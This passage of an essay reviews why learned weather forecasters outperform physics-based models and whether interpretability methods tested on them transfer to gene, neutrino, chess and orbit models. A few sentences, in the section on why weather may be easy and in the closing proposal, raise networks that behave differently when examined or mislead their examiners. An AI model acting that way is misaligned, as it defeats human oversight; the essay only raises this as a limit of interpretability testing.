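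The simpler reading is that more steps mean more mistakes. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) splits the error in a step-by-step forecast into two parts:

error after a step = new error made in this step + earlier errors carried forward

The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour network takes about nine to reach the end of its useful range. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) also found that networks trained on a plasma simulator accumulated less error with steps of 2 or 3 seconds than with steps of 1 second, which it attributes to taking fewer steps.

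The best evidence for this reading comes from a forecaster called GEM-3. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (Levang, Bartolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company Salient, describes a version of the network trained to take steps of 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours. Steps of 3 to 24 hours did about equally well over 15 days, and only the 1-hour step failed. If shorter steps harmed forecasts mainly by exposing the network to fast motions, 3-hour steps should have been clearly worse than 24-hour ones. Training on mixed steps also made the 1-hour forecasts much more stable than those of a network trained on 1-hour steps alone, mainly by reducing a slow drift in the average state of large regions, which has little to do with the butterfly effect. Steps of 48 hours were worse than 24-hour ones, so skipping more of the fast motions does not always improve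 forecasts.

Comparisons of step length also depend on training time. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) compared daily and six-hourly versions of one network in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. After equal numbers of training updates, the daily version had the smaller error in the height of the 500 hectopascal surface, 32 m against 42 m. But the six-hourly version did better once it had four times as many updates. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that FengWu and Aurora both take six-hour steps, but only FengWu's energy drifts badly in long forecasts, so step length can't be the whole cause of the drift.

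However, extra mistakes at each step don't easily explain why small differences grew faster in the 1-hour Pangu-Weather. Two forecasts that start from nearly the same state make nearly the same new errors, so those errors shouldn't drive them apart. The differences also grew first at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, as theory predicts. But the network may simply have been unstable. At the smallest scales, the differences grew larger than is possible in real weather, and they didn't always grow fastest where it was raining. Forecasts near the poles could become so unphysical that the researchers excluded latitudes beyond 60 degrees. They call the growth "butterfly-like" and say further study is needed to separate it cleanly from instability.

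### From accurate forecasts to excess skill

The group's abstract contrasts the networks with physics-based models, but their largest caveat, in the discussion, is that the surprising accuracy is "not necessarily about comparison with the NWP models", meaning the physics-based ones. They were surprised that forecasting from past data works at all. One old estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method like the clerk's table for the pendulum, which forecasts by finding a past day that closely matches today. Neural networks can instead fit a smooth rule and apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

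The explanation can still be extended to excess skill, but the evidence doesn't support both halves of it equally. Avoiding fast error growth probably gives the networks little advantage today. In the group's runs with the largest starting errors, errors grew at similar rates in the networks and the physics-based models. This fits the estimate Selz and Craig cite, that the butterfly effect takes over only once starting errors are about a tenth of their present size.

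The remaining possible source of skill is a better estimate of the average effect of small scales. Physics-based models get this effect from formulas for unresolved processes, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the leading source of uncertainty in such models. A network that learned the effect from data could do better. The researchers point out that networks trained on coarsened output from detailed simulations reproduce the simulated climate closely, which suggests that networks can learn it. But the Lorenz 96 experiments don't include a physics-based model with an imperfect formula, so they don't test whether a network can beat such a model by learning the average effect more accurately.

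### How much smoothing is worth

A less interesting explanation is that common error measures reward smooth forecasts. Beucler and colleagues describe many successful networks as acting like filters that pass only large patterns, partly because of their training objective and partly because of their long time steps. As in the experiment that corrected one variable, a realistic outcome picked at random has a typical error 1.41 times that of the average of the possible outcomes, so the smooth average has a 29% lower error even though both forecasts use the same knowledge.

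The figures for ACE2.5-ERA5 are consistent with this. Five days ahead, a single realistic forecast missed the height of the 500 hectopascal surface by 63 m, and the average of nine such forecasts missed it by about 47 m. McGibbon and colleagues found that the ratio of the two errors was within 1% of the 1.34 that theory predicts for nine forecasts. ECMWF's main high-resolution forecast is a single unsmoothed run, so smoothing could account for a sizeable part of any lead over it in average error.

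A fairer comparison uses ensembles and a score that also rewards a realistic spread:

score = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is the actual value, x is a forecast from the ensemble, and x′ is another forecast from the same ensemble. A lower score is better. If all the forecasts are the same smooth map, the second term is zero and the ensemble gets no credit for its uncertainty. GEM-3 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on this score for every variable and range that Levang and colleagues show, and GenCast has also beaten it, which smoothing can't easily explain.

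But these scores can favor networks, and in some comparisons there may be no excess skill to explain. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that networks have an unfair advantage when they are judged by the score they trained on, or against the reanalysis they trained on. Both problems apply to GEM-3, which trained partly on this score and which Salient checked against ERA5. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) also found ECMWF's physics-based ensemble substantially better than its learned one at every range it studied.

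Two other results suggest that learned forecasters keep some of their advantage once smoothing is removed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that ensemble networks do better than physics-based models on record-breaking heat, where earlier studies had found learned forecasters worse. *WP-MIP* reports gains from hybrids in which a learned forecaster guides a physics-based model. If the network's advantage were only smoothness, the physics-based model, which produces its own small-scale detail, would gain little from that guidance.

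### Systematic errors and storm records

Physics-based models also repeat some errors, such as forecasting temperatures that are too low over a particular mountain range. These errors are smaller in ERA5 because observations regularly correct it, so a network trained on ERA5 may learn to avoid errors that the underlying model would make. If this explains the network's extra skill, a simple statistical correction of the physics-based forecasts should remove its advantage.

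*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* applied such corrections to both of ECMWF's ensembles, which considerably narrowed the gap between them. But the physics-based ensemble was ahead, so the study shows only that systematic errors can explain much of the gap between two systems. Hurricane tracks are better evidence against this explanation. DeepMind's three-day Atlantic track error in 2025 was 24% smaller than that of HCCA, a blend that already corrects its member models. Biegert and colleagues' test on extremes also removed many systematic errors from every model, and the learned forecasters still did better in most settings. But that test compared single forecasts, so smoothing may have helped the learned forecasters.

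Extra storm data are a strong candidate for the source of the added skill in forecasting hurricane intensity. DeepMind trained its model partly on an archive of nearly 5,000 storms, while a network trained only on ERA5 learns from storms that are much too weak. Beucler and colleagues show the difference for Typhoon Saola in 2023, when Pangu-Weather and GenCast forecast a broadly realistic track for the first few days but forecast its intensity poorly. As with ECMWF's correction to AIFS, a small second model recovered much of the skill from their coarse forecasts. The networks lacked accurate records of how strong a storm becomes in given surroundings.

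Storm data are a weaker explanation for skill at forecasting tracks, because ECMWF's AIFS also beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but had no skill at intensity. GEM-3 trained only on ERA5, so storm data can't explain its global scores. DeepMind could measure the contribution of storm data directly by retraining its hurricane model without the archive.

The networks' extra skill therefore probably has several sources, and how much each contributes depends on what is measured. Smoothing matters most when a network's forecast is compared with a single sharp run of a physics-based model, and storm records matter most for forecasts of storm intensity. A better estimate of the average effect of small-scale processes could explain some of the remaining lead in storm tracks and ensemble scores, but nobody has shown that it does.

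### Looking for the excess skill inside a network

None of the studies of internals described so far set out to find the source of the skill beyond physics-based models. MacMillan and Ouellette say they aim to find an interpretable version of what GraphCast does, not to predict better than traditional methods. Gu and Last's mesh feature comes closer to explaining the extra skill, since removing it raised GraphCast's error by 19%. But GraphCast needs that feature to forecast well at all, and a physics-based model may do the same job in another way, so the feature may not account for GraphCast's advantage.

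To find the source of the network's extra skill, researchers would have to compare days when it clearly beat the physics-based model with days when the two were about equal. Suppose that removing one feature adds 3 m to the network's error on both sets of days, while removing another adds 10 m on the days when the network was ahead and almost nothing on the rest. Only the second would be a candidate source of the extra skill. The researchers would need to match the two sets for season and difficulty, because if the network happened to lead mostly in winter, a feature for winter storms would also look like a source.

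There may be no feature in the network that explains its extra skill. If the network gains from smoothing, or from lacking fast error growth, the cause is something it doesn't do, so no feature will represent it. A learned estimate of the average effect of clouds, by contrast, would be a calculation somewhere in the network, with inputs such as humidity and temperature and an output such as heating. If true, this explanation would be the most useful one for interpretability researchers.

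### Fitting equations to weather data

Instead of interpreting a network, researchers can fit equations to the data and read those. The best-known method for weather data is WSINDy, short for Weak form Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics. *Influence of initial conditions on data-driven model identification and information entropy* (2023) describes how it works. A person first writes a library of terms that might appear in the equation:

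∂u/∂t = w₁u + w₂u² + w₃ ∂u/∂x + w₄ u ∂u/∂x + w₅ ∂²u/∂x² + …

The program then looks for weights w that fit the data with as few terms as possible. In the original version, it fits all the weights, sets the small ones to zero, and fits the rest again. If only w₄ and w₅ remain nonzero, the equation describes u carrying itself along and spreading out.

Weather data are noisy, and calculating a rate of change from noisy values makes the noise worse. *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations* (2020) avoids this by multiplying both sides by a smooth function φ, which is zero at the edges of the region, and adding up the result:

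∫∫ φ (∂u/∂t) dx dt = −∫∫ u (∂φ/∂t) dx dt

The derivative now applies to φ, which is known exactly. *Asymptotic consistency of the WSINDy algorithm in the limit of continuum data* (Messenger and Bortz, 2022) proves that with enough data the method finds the right equation for a wide class of systems, including the standard equations of fluid flow. For some other systems, the method is certain to find false terms once the noise passes a critical level, though averaging neighbouring values first can often prevent this.

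*Unveiling what's under the hood in AI weather models* (2025), an Eos article, describes a test on the atmosphere in which Minor and colleagues used the method WSINDy to recover the known equations from simulated flows and from a global dataset that combined a model with real observations. The method still needs work on some equations, including realistic ones for the wind. *LLM-PDESR* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that WSINDy gave a "severely overfitted, unphysical expression" for ERA5 winds over the North Pacific. That was a hard case because the task was to describe a three-dimensional flow along a single dimension.

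An equation is much easier to read than GraphCast, and physicists can check every term. But recovering the known equations doesn't help explain the excess skill, since physics-based models already contain them. The combined data in Minor and colleagues' test also came partly from a model built on those equations. WSINDy could find something new only if a person had put the right term in its library.

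The two approaches might work better together. Researchers could run GraphCast and a physics-based model for six hours from the same state, subtract one forecast from the other, and fit an equation to the difference over many starting states. A short equation that fit well would be a readable guess at what the physics-based model lacks. Researchers would first have to account for GraphCast's smoothing, because the fitted equation could otherwise include it as a real process that spreads heat or momentum.

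### A test with a simulated atmosphere

The excess skill is hard to check because nobody knows the exact effect of unresolved processes in the real atmosphere, though researchers could know it in a simulated one. The following test is a proposal, and none of the work described here includes a full run of it.

Researchers would start with a simulator fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly, such as ICON at 2.5 km, and treat its output as the real weather. They would average that output onto a 100 km grid and record how much motions smaller than a grid cell heated, moistened and pushed the air in each cell. Then they would train a network on the averaged weather alone and compare it with a conventional model that uses ordinary formulas for clouds on the same grid.

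If the network won, the researchers could test the explanations one at a time:

- If its lead came from smoothing, it should vanish when ensembles compete and the score rewards a realistic spread.
- If the conventional model's systematic errors were responsible, a statistical correction of its forecasts should close the gap.
- If the network had a better estimate of the average effect of small motions, giving the conventional model the recorded average for each kind of situation should close it instead.

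Extra storm data couldn't contribute, because the network would have none.

The same records would let interpretability researchers check their explanations of the excess skill against known answers. To test a claim that a group of features estimates the heating from thunderstorms, they could compare the features' values with the heating recorded in the simulator. They could also strengthen the features and check whether the forecast changed as it would with extra heating.

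Parts of this exist. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on PlaSim, but its grid spacing is about 300 km and it represents clouds with formulas. They recommend high-resolution global models for future work. Those models still need formulas for droplets and turbulence, but that matters less here because the simulator's behaviour is treated as the truth. However, a network that learned the average effect of simulated storms might still fail to learn the average effect of real ones.

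A small version could use Lorenz 96. The conventional model would use the equation for the slow variables and replace the 32 fast ones with a simple fitted formula. Both this model and the neural network would start from slightly wrong values. Researchers could calculate the true average of the sum of the fast variables for any arrangement of the slow ones, then look for that average inside the network. An interpretability method that couldn't find it in a system with eight slow variables would be hard to trust on GraphCast.

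## Whether the lessons carry over to fields without known equations

A method that found the average effect of clouds inside a network trained on simulated weather would have passed a demanding test. But most people who want to interpret networks care about ones that model living cells or write text, where nobody can write down the right answers. How much success with weather networks counts in those fields depends on which lessons carry over.

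### What an error rate is worth

The argument for transfer is that researchers can use weather to calibrate interpretability methods, much as a laboratory tries a new blood test on patients whose diagnosis it knows before using it on patients whose diagnosis it doesn't. They could count how many of the claims a method produces about a learned forecaster are false, then discount the claims it produces about a cell model accordingly. *LAWFUL* (2026) similarly judges claims about a network's internal computation against a known physical law instead of the network's accuracy, and expects the approach to extend to other physical settings.

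Just as a positive blood test is more likely to be wrong when the disease is rare, a claim that passes a check is more likely to be wrong when few of the claims tested are true. Suppose researchers make 100 claims about features in a forecaster, 20 of which are true, and a check passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. It passes 16 true claims and 8 false ones, so a third of the claims that pass are wrong. If they use the same check on 100 claims about a cell model, only 5 of which are true, it passes 4 true claims and 9 or 10 false ones, so about 70% of those that pass are wrong.

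Researchers can therefore use weather forecasting to measure how often a check passes true and false claims. In another field, the share of passed claims that are false also depends on how good the researchers' guesses are, and those guesses will probably be worse without equations to guide them.

### Learning from a network by looking inside it

An older idea, "microscope AI", depends on such methods working where nobody knows the answer. Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and attributed it to Olah, an interpretability researcher. Developers would train a network to predict, and people would then study its internals and act on what they learned. The network would be "a way of learning about the world without directly taking actions in it". In the comments, Olah credits Nick Cammarata with the term, and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen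 with much of the thinking behind it.

A learned forecaster is close to what they had in mind, because it makes predictions, takes no actions and outperforms specialists at a narrow task. Olah guessed that a strong go program must contain abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Daniel Filan was less convinced when he reviewed the post later. Go players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and their estimates of the chance of winning, but he knew of no new go knowledge that came from examining a program's internals. He added that mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of go's late endgame, so researchers could check whether a program implements it. As far as he knew, nobody had found out. His suggestion applies the argument for studying weather forecasters on a smaller scale, by starting with the part of go that already has a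 theory.

Even if researchers understood a network perfectly, Sullivan's link uncertainty would remain, because the world may not work as the network does. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) draws a similar lesson from interpretability's mixed record in scientific discovery: researchers are interpreting the model, not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis that scientists then have to test in the field itself.

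### Why weather may be unusually easy

One objection to applying these lessons to other fields is that the weather studies relied heavily on physical knowledge. Without the concept of a cyclone and a textbook balance to judge their edits by, MacMillan and Ouellette would have had little idea which of the 4,096 numbered directions to examine first.

Forecasters are also small, and they don't pursue goals. GraphCast's training rewarded only forecasts close to ERA5, so nothing in its training would lead it to behave differently when someone examines it. Olah says in the same discussion that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of actions, can go wrong in many more ways than networks trained to predict. An error rate measured on forecasters would not include errors that arise when a network misleads its examiners.

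The third objection is mathematical. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, derive a limit on how badly a linear probe can do when it estimates the change in a physical quantity from a network's activations:

average squared error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a small term that depends on the time step

Here ε is the network's own prediction error, Var(x) measures how much the state x varies, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. K measures how sharply the quantity curves as the state changes. K is zero for simple sums and differences such as vorticity, and above zero for kinetic energy, which is ½v² per kilogram of air. A straight-line estimate of kinetic energy that is exact near 20 m/s gives 400 joules per kilogram at 30 m/s, but the true value is 450.

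Many of the large-scale quantities that meteorologists care about have a K of zero or close to it. At a fixed latitude, for instance, the geostrophic wind is proportional to a difference in height. Simple probes should therefore do well on a good forecaster, however well they do elsewhere. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a network might represent a sharply curved quantity in a form that a linear probe can read.

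Important structure in some other networks seems to be curved. Researchers at Goodfire found that Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, arranges species along a curved surface that matches the established tree of life. Some of these researchers think sparse autoencoders capture such shapes poorly.

### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

Planetary orbits should be an easier case than weather, because the law that governs them can be written on one line. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems in which planets orbit a sun without pulling on each other. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

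To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, they fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on new tasks. A network that represents an orbit by its masses, relative positions and velocities should quickly learn any simple function of those quantities. They tried 100 such functions. The network often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

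They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between planet and sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for a short formula that fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. One had the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

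This network is a real example of the sceptic's pendulum case, with near-perfect predictions and no sign of the law behind them. But two features of the set-up may have made the law harder to find. The force is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit, so the positions contain little information about it. The comparison model received the mass directly.

The data were also coarse. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values across 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, in steps of about 2 million km. Half of the sequences recorded positions weekly. In a week, the Sun's gravity pulls a planet at the Earth's distance about 1 million km away from a straight line, or half a step. The force would barely show in successive positions, so it may have been easier for a network to learn the shape and timing of the whole orbit, as Kepler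 did. But neither problem explains why the formula lacks the distance, which anyone can calculate from a single pair of positions.

Internò and colleagues argue that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes the network and so can destroy what it is supposed to measure. They instead left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. Such probes recovered the inverse-square pattern under conditions outside the training data. They report correlations above 0.90 for their method, compared with about 0.05 when fine-tuning destroyed the structure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

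The two results are compatible. The probe shows that the inverse-square pattern can be read from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it to predict orbits. Finding the pattern is unsurprising, because the distance follows from the input. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network builds on Newton's quantities when it learns something new, and it could fail that test even though its activations contain the pattern.

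Fine-tuning can also make a test overstate what a network already knew. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted poorly. As one would expect from those predictions, a probe on the unchanged networks couldn't recover the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the estimates were within 18% on average, so the test appeared to find knowledge that the networks had only just acquired.

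Their successes with fluids also call for some caution. In a simulated turbulent layer, their method recovered the relation E ≈ 1.48P between energy and pressure, where the true factor is 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so multiplying it by 1.5 at every point and adding up the results gives the current energy without any network. Their comparison with the raw inputs used a regression on the whole flattened map, which makes that rule much harder to find.

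Researchers could catch both kinds of error only because they knew the force and the energy. This is a reason to calibrate a test on physical systems before relying on it elsewhere. It also suggests that the calibration has to cover several systems, since fine-tuning gave a false negative in one and a false positive in another.

Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The network seemed to keep only the information about the board that it needed to predict moves. A forecasting model might similarly merge states of the atmosphere that lead to the same weather six hours later, even where a meteorologist would distinguish them.

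### Biology's claim to be the better test

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active thousands of genes are in each of tens of millions of cells. One researcher who has extensively tested two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT, argues that biological models are the best real testbed available for interpretability. Biologists have databases of known interactions between genes and proteins, and they can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to silence or activate a gene in a living cell and see which other genes respond.

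Meteorologists lack that last advantage. They can weaken the vorticity feature in GraphCast, but they can't weaken a real hurricane's vorticity to see whether the storm responds the same way, so they have to rely on a simulator. But their equations can predict how large an effect should be, whereas a gene database usually lists only links that someone has already found, so a link missing from it may still be real.

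Biologists had hoped to read gene regulation from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much its representation of one gene draws on those of others. They expected that if one gene controls another, a head would connect the two. The researcher ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their connections matched a curated list of known regulatory links, then removed the top-ranked heads and tested how well the model predicted responses to CRISPR experiments. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 made no significant difference, but removing 20 heads at random made the predictions significantly worse.

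The removals did affect the rest of the network. Removing the heads that best matched textbook knowledge changed Geneformer's direct output 23 times as much as removing random heads. Yet the predictions that should have needed those heads did not depend on them.

The choice of task may explain this. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and simple facts such as how much a gene's activity varies between cells can identify them. In one type of cell, a ranking based only on such facts placed a responding gene above an unresponsive one 94% of the time, and adding information from the attention heads improved it by essentially nothing. A task that hardly requires knowledge of gene regulation is a poor test of whether a network has that knowledge. The result is still a warning for interpretability, because agreement with known biology was misleading about what the predictions depended on.

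Later work by the same researcher supports the objection about choosing features by their labels. The researcher used sparse autoencoders to find 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. In each layer, between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biological concepts. The researcher then switched off each of the 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer and recorded which later features changed. Of the 20 features with the most connections, 8 matched nothing in the biological databases. A study limited to features with biological names would have missed those 8, just as a search for weather features in GraphCast would have missed its mesh feature.

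Some of the evidence is positive. Many of Geneformer's connected features are biologically related, and one chain runs from DNA repair to the response to DNA damage and then to cell division. Researchers can find such chains without knowing any equations, although they need a database to recognise them. Strengthening certain late features also shifted the model's representation of a cell towards that of a mature cell.

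Biology's weakness as a test is that its models may not be very skilful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared five single-cell models with deliberately simple linear formulas for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, and none of the five did better. Explaining a single-cell model might therefore mean explaining predictions that a few averages could match. The lead of learned weather forecasters over other methods is far better established.

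Work on Geneformer also came close to confirming an interpretation with a new experiment. Theodoris and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulated genetic changes in the model pointed to a previously unrecognised regulator in heart muscle cells, and laboratory work then supported the finding. But because they changed the model's input and observed its response, the experiment confirmed a prediction without testing an explanation of the steps inside the network.

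### Neutrino features that one task ignores

Particle physics lies between weather and biology, because physicists understand their detectors well enough to simulate them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a network for IceCube, a neutrino telescope buried in the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino interacts, light sensors record pulses, which PolarBERT compresses into 256 numbers. A small final network, called a head, uses only those numbers to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The pulses were simulated, so the researchers knew the true direction.

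The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the 256 numbers, and used separate data to find and test features. To pass, a feature had to distinguish one kind of event from another even among events with similar brightness, pulse counts and direction, and very few did. The best feature was active for bright events with few doubtful pulses, the ones more likely to be noise. When the researchers trained four autoencoders from different random starts, a similar feature appeared in all four and met the full standard in three.

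They then removed features and measured the effect on the direction estimate. Separately, they trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be, and repeated the removals:

| Removed | Change in direction error | 1 + predicted error, in degrees, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events (1 feature) | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| Doubtful pulses (1 feature) | 0.00° | 0.94 |
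| All features that favour clean events (194) | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| All features that favour doubtful pulses (135) | −0.01° | 0.92 |

For comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. The direction head barely used the features that had passed every test, while the second head depended on several of them. That makes sense, because a bright, clean event is easier to locate whatever direction it comes from.

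Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also looked for what the direction head does use. Across all events, one combination of the 256 numbers accounted for 98% of the head's total sensitivity, and it matched none of the concepts they could name. For the typical event, though, it accounted for almost none of the sensitivity, so the head doesn't rely on it for every estimate. They also found a feature that rises with brightness but failed their tests as a measure of brightness. Setting it to zero worsened the direction estimate by 11 to 15 degrees for clean events, and raising it above its natural value also made the estimate worse.

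These results make it hard to apply an error rate from one field to another. The claim "the network uses this feature" was false for the direction head but true for another head that read the same numbers. In GraphCast, removing Gu and Last's convection and vorticity features changed hurricane forecasts more than removing unrelated ones, but generalising from that success would have led to the wrong conclusion about the direction head.

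The checks carried over well. Separate test data, matched controls and repeated autoencoders came from other fields, and they revealed the mistake here. The interpretation was also useful in practice, because the unused information led the researchers to build the second head. When they kept only the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median direction error fell from 51 degrees to 3.2, compared with 20.2 when they kept the brightest 20%. A linear classifier that used all 256 numbers did nearly as well as the second head, at 3.4 degrees, so the named features helped explain the selection but weren't needed to make it.

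### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess has no equation for a good move, but a much stronger player can supply a standard. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Unlike the AI weather forecasters, it learned by pursuing a goal. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that regressions could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game.

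Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with an inferior one, and searched for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

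v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the inferior one. Among all such directions, they chose one with few nonzero entries. No step required a name for the concept.

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already play it and could learn it from examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if directions drawn from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions drawn from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

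Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was so small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores change by whole puzzles and only 8 of 13 concepts improve, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

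A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. With the weaker version of AlphaZero, the researchers controlled for this by teaching some copies from random AlphaZero positions, and those copies improved much less. The researchers ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. The grandmasters also saw only positions and AlphaZero's moves, never a description of a concept. The researchers used the network's activations to choose the examples, so teaching another group from random AlphaZero positions would show whether looking inside the network had added anything to watching it play.

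With that control, the study would answer Filan's complaint about go. Even without it, the study is the best evidence here that researchers can take something useful from a superhuman network without naming it first. But chess is a favourable case, because AlphaZero can produce any number of worked examples and grade the answers. A biologist who found an unnamed concept in Geneformer would have to run experiments to find out whether it was useful.

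### A test with the physics withheld

The dispute turns largely on how much of the success in weather came from the methods and how much from the researchers' knowledge of physics. An experiment could separate the two. What follows is a proposal:

1. Researchers simulate a planet with an unfamiliar rotation rate and atmosphere, and train a forecaster on the output. The unfamiliar planet matters because anyone who has seen a weather map might recognise the Earth's weather even without labels.
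2. One team receives the network and its data with all names and units removed, so that temperature might be "variable 31". A second team receives the same material with the names and the equations.
3. Both teams write down their claims before anyone scores them, with numbers attached. For example, a team might claim that strengthening feature 812 by 10% raises variable 31 by two to four units at neighbouring nodes and leaves variable 9 unchanged.
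4. A third group scores the claims on new data, using the simulator's equations. It also scores claims that each team made, without knowing it, about a network with random weights.

The teams would need to make many claims. If 6 of 20 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. If 30 of 100 were wrong, the range would narrow to about 22% to 40%, or somewhat wider if several claims depended on the same feature. Representation, use and algorithm claims would need separate scores, since the neutrino and gene studies show how easily a representation claim can be right when a use claim is wrong. If the teams used language models to label features, those models would also have to work from the disguised data, because their training text includes plenty of meteorology.

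If the team without physics had an error rate similar to the other team's, the methods themselves would deserve some of the credit, and researchers would have a reason to trust them on networks in fields without known equations. If it did much worse, the weather results would overstate how well the methods work in those fields. Neither result would show whether the methods work on networks that might mislead the people examining them.

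The neutrino study comes closest to this design. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained their autoencoder and chose its settings without any physical labels. But they then ranked the features by how well each matched concepts they already knew, so they withheld the physics only from the autoencoder.

Biologists could run a version of this test in living cells that meteorologists can't run on the atmosphere. They could trace an unfamiliar chain of features in Geneformer, record which genes should respond if the chain reflects real biology, then silence the gene at the start of the chain. They would also have to record what they would predict from simple gene-level facts, because correctly forecasting a response in genes that respond to everything would prove little.
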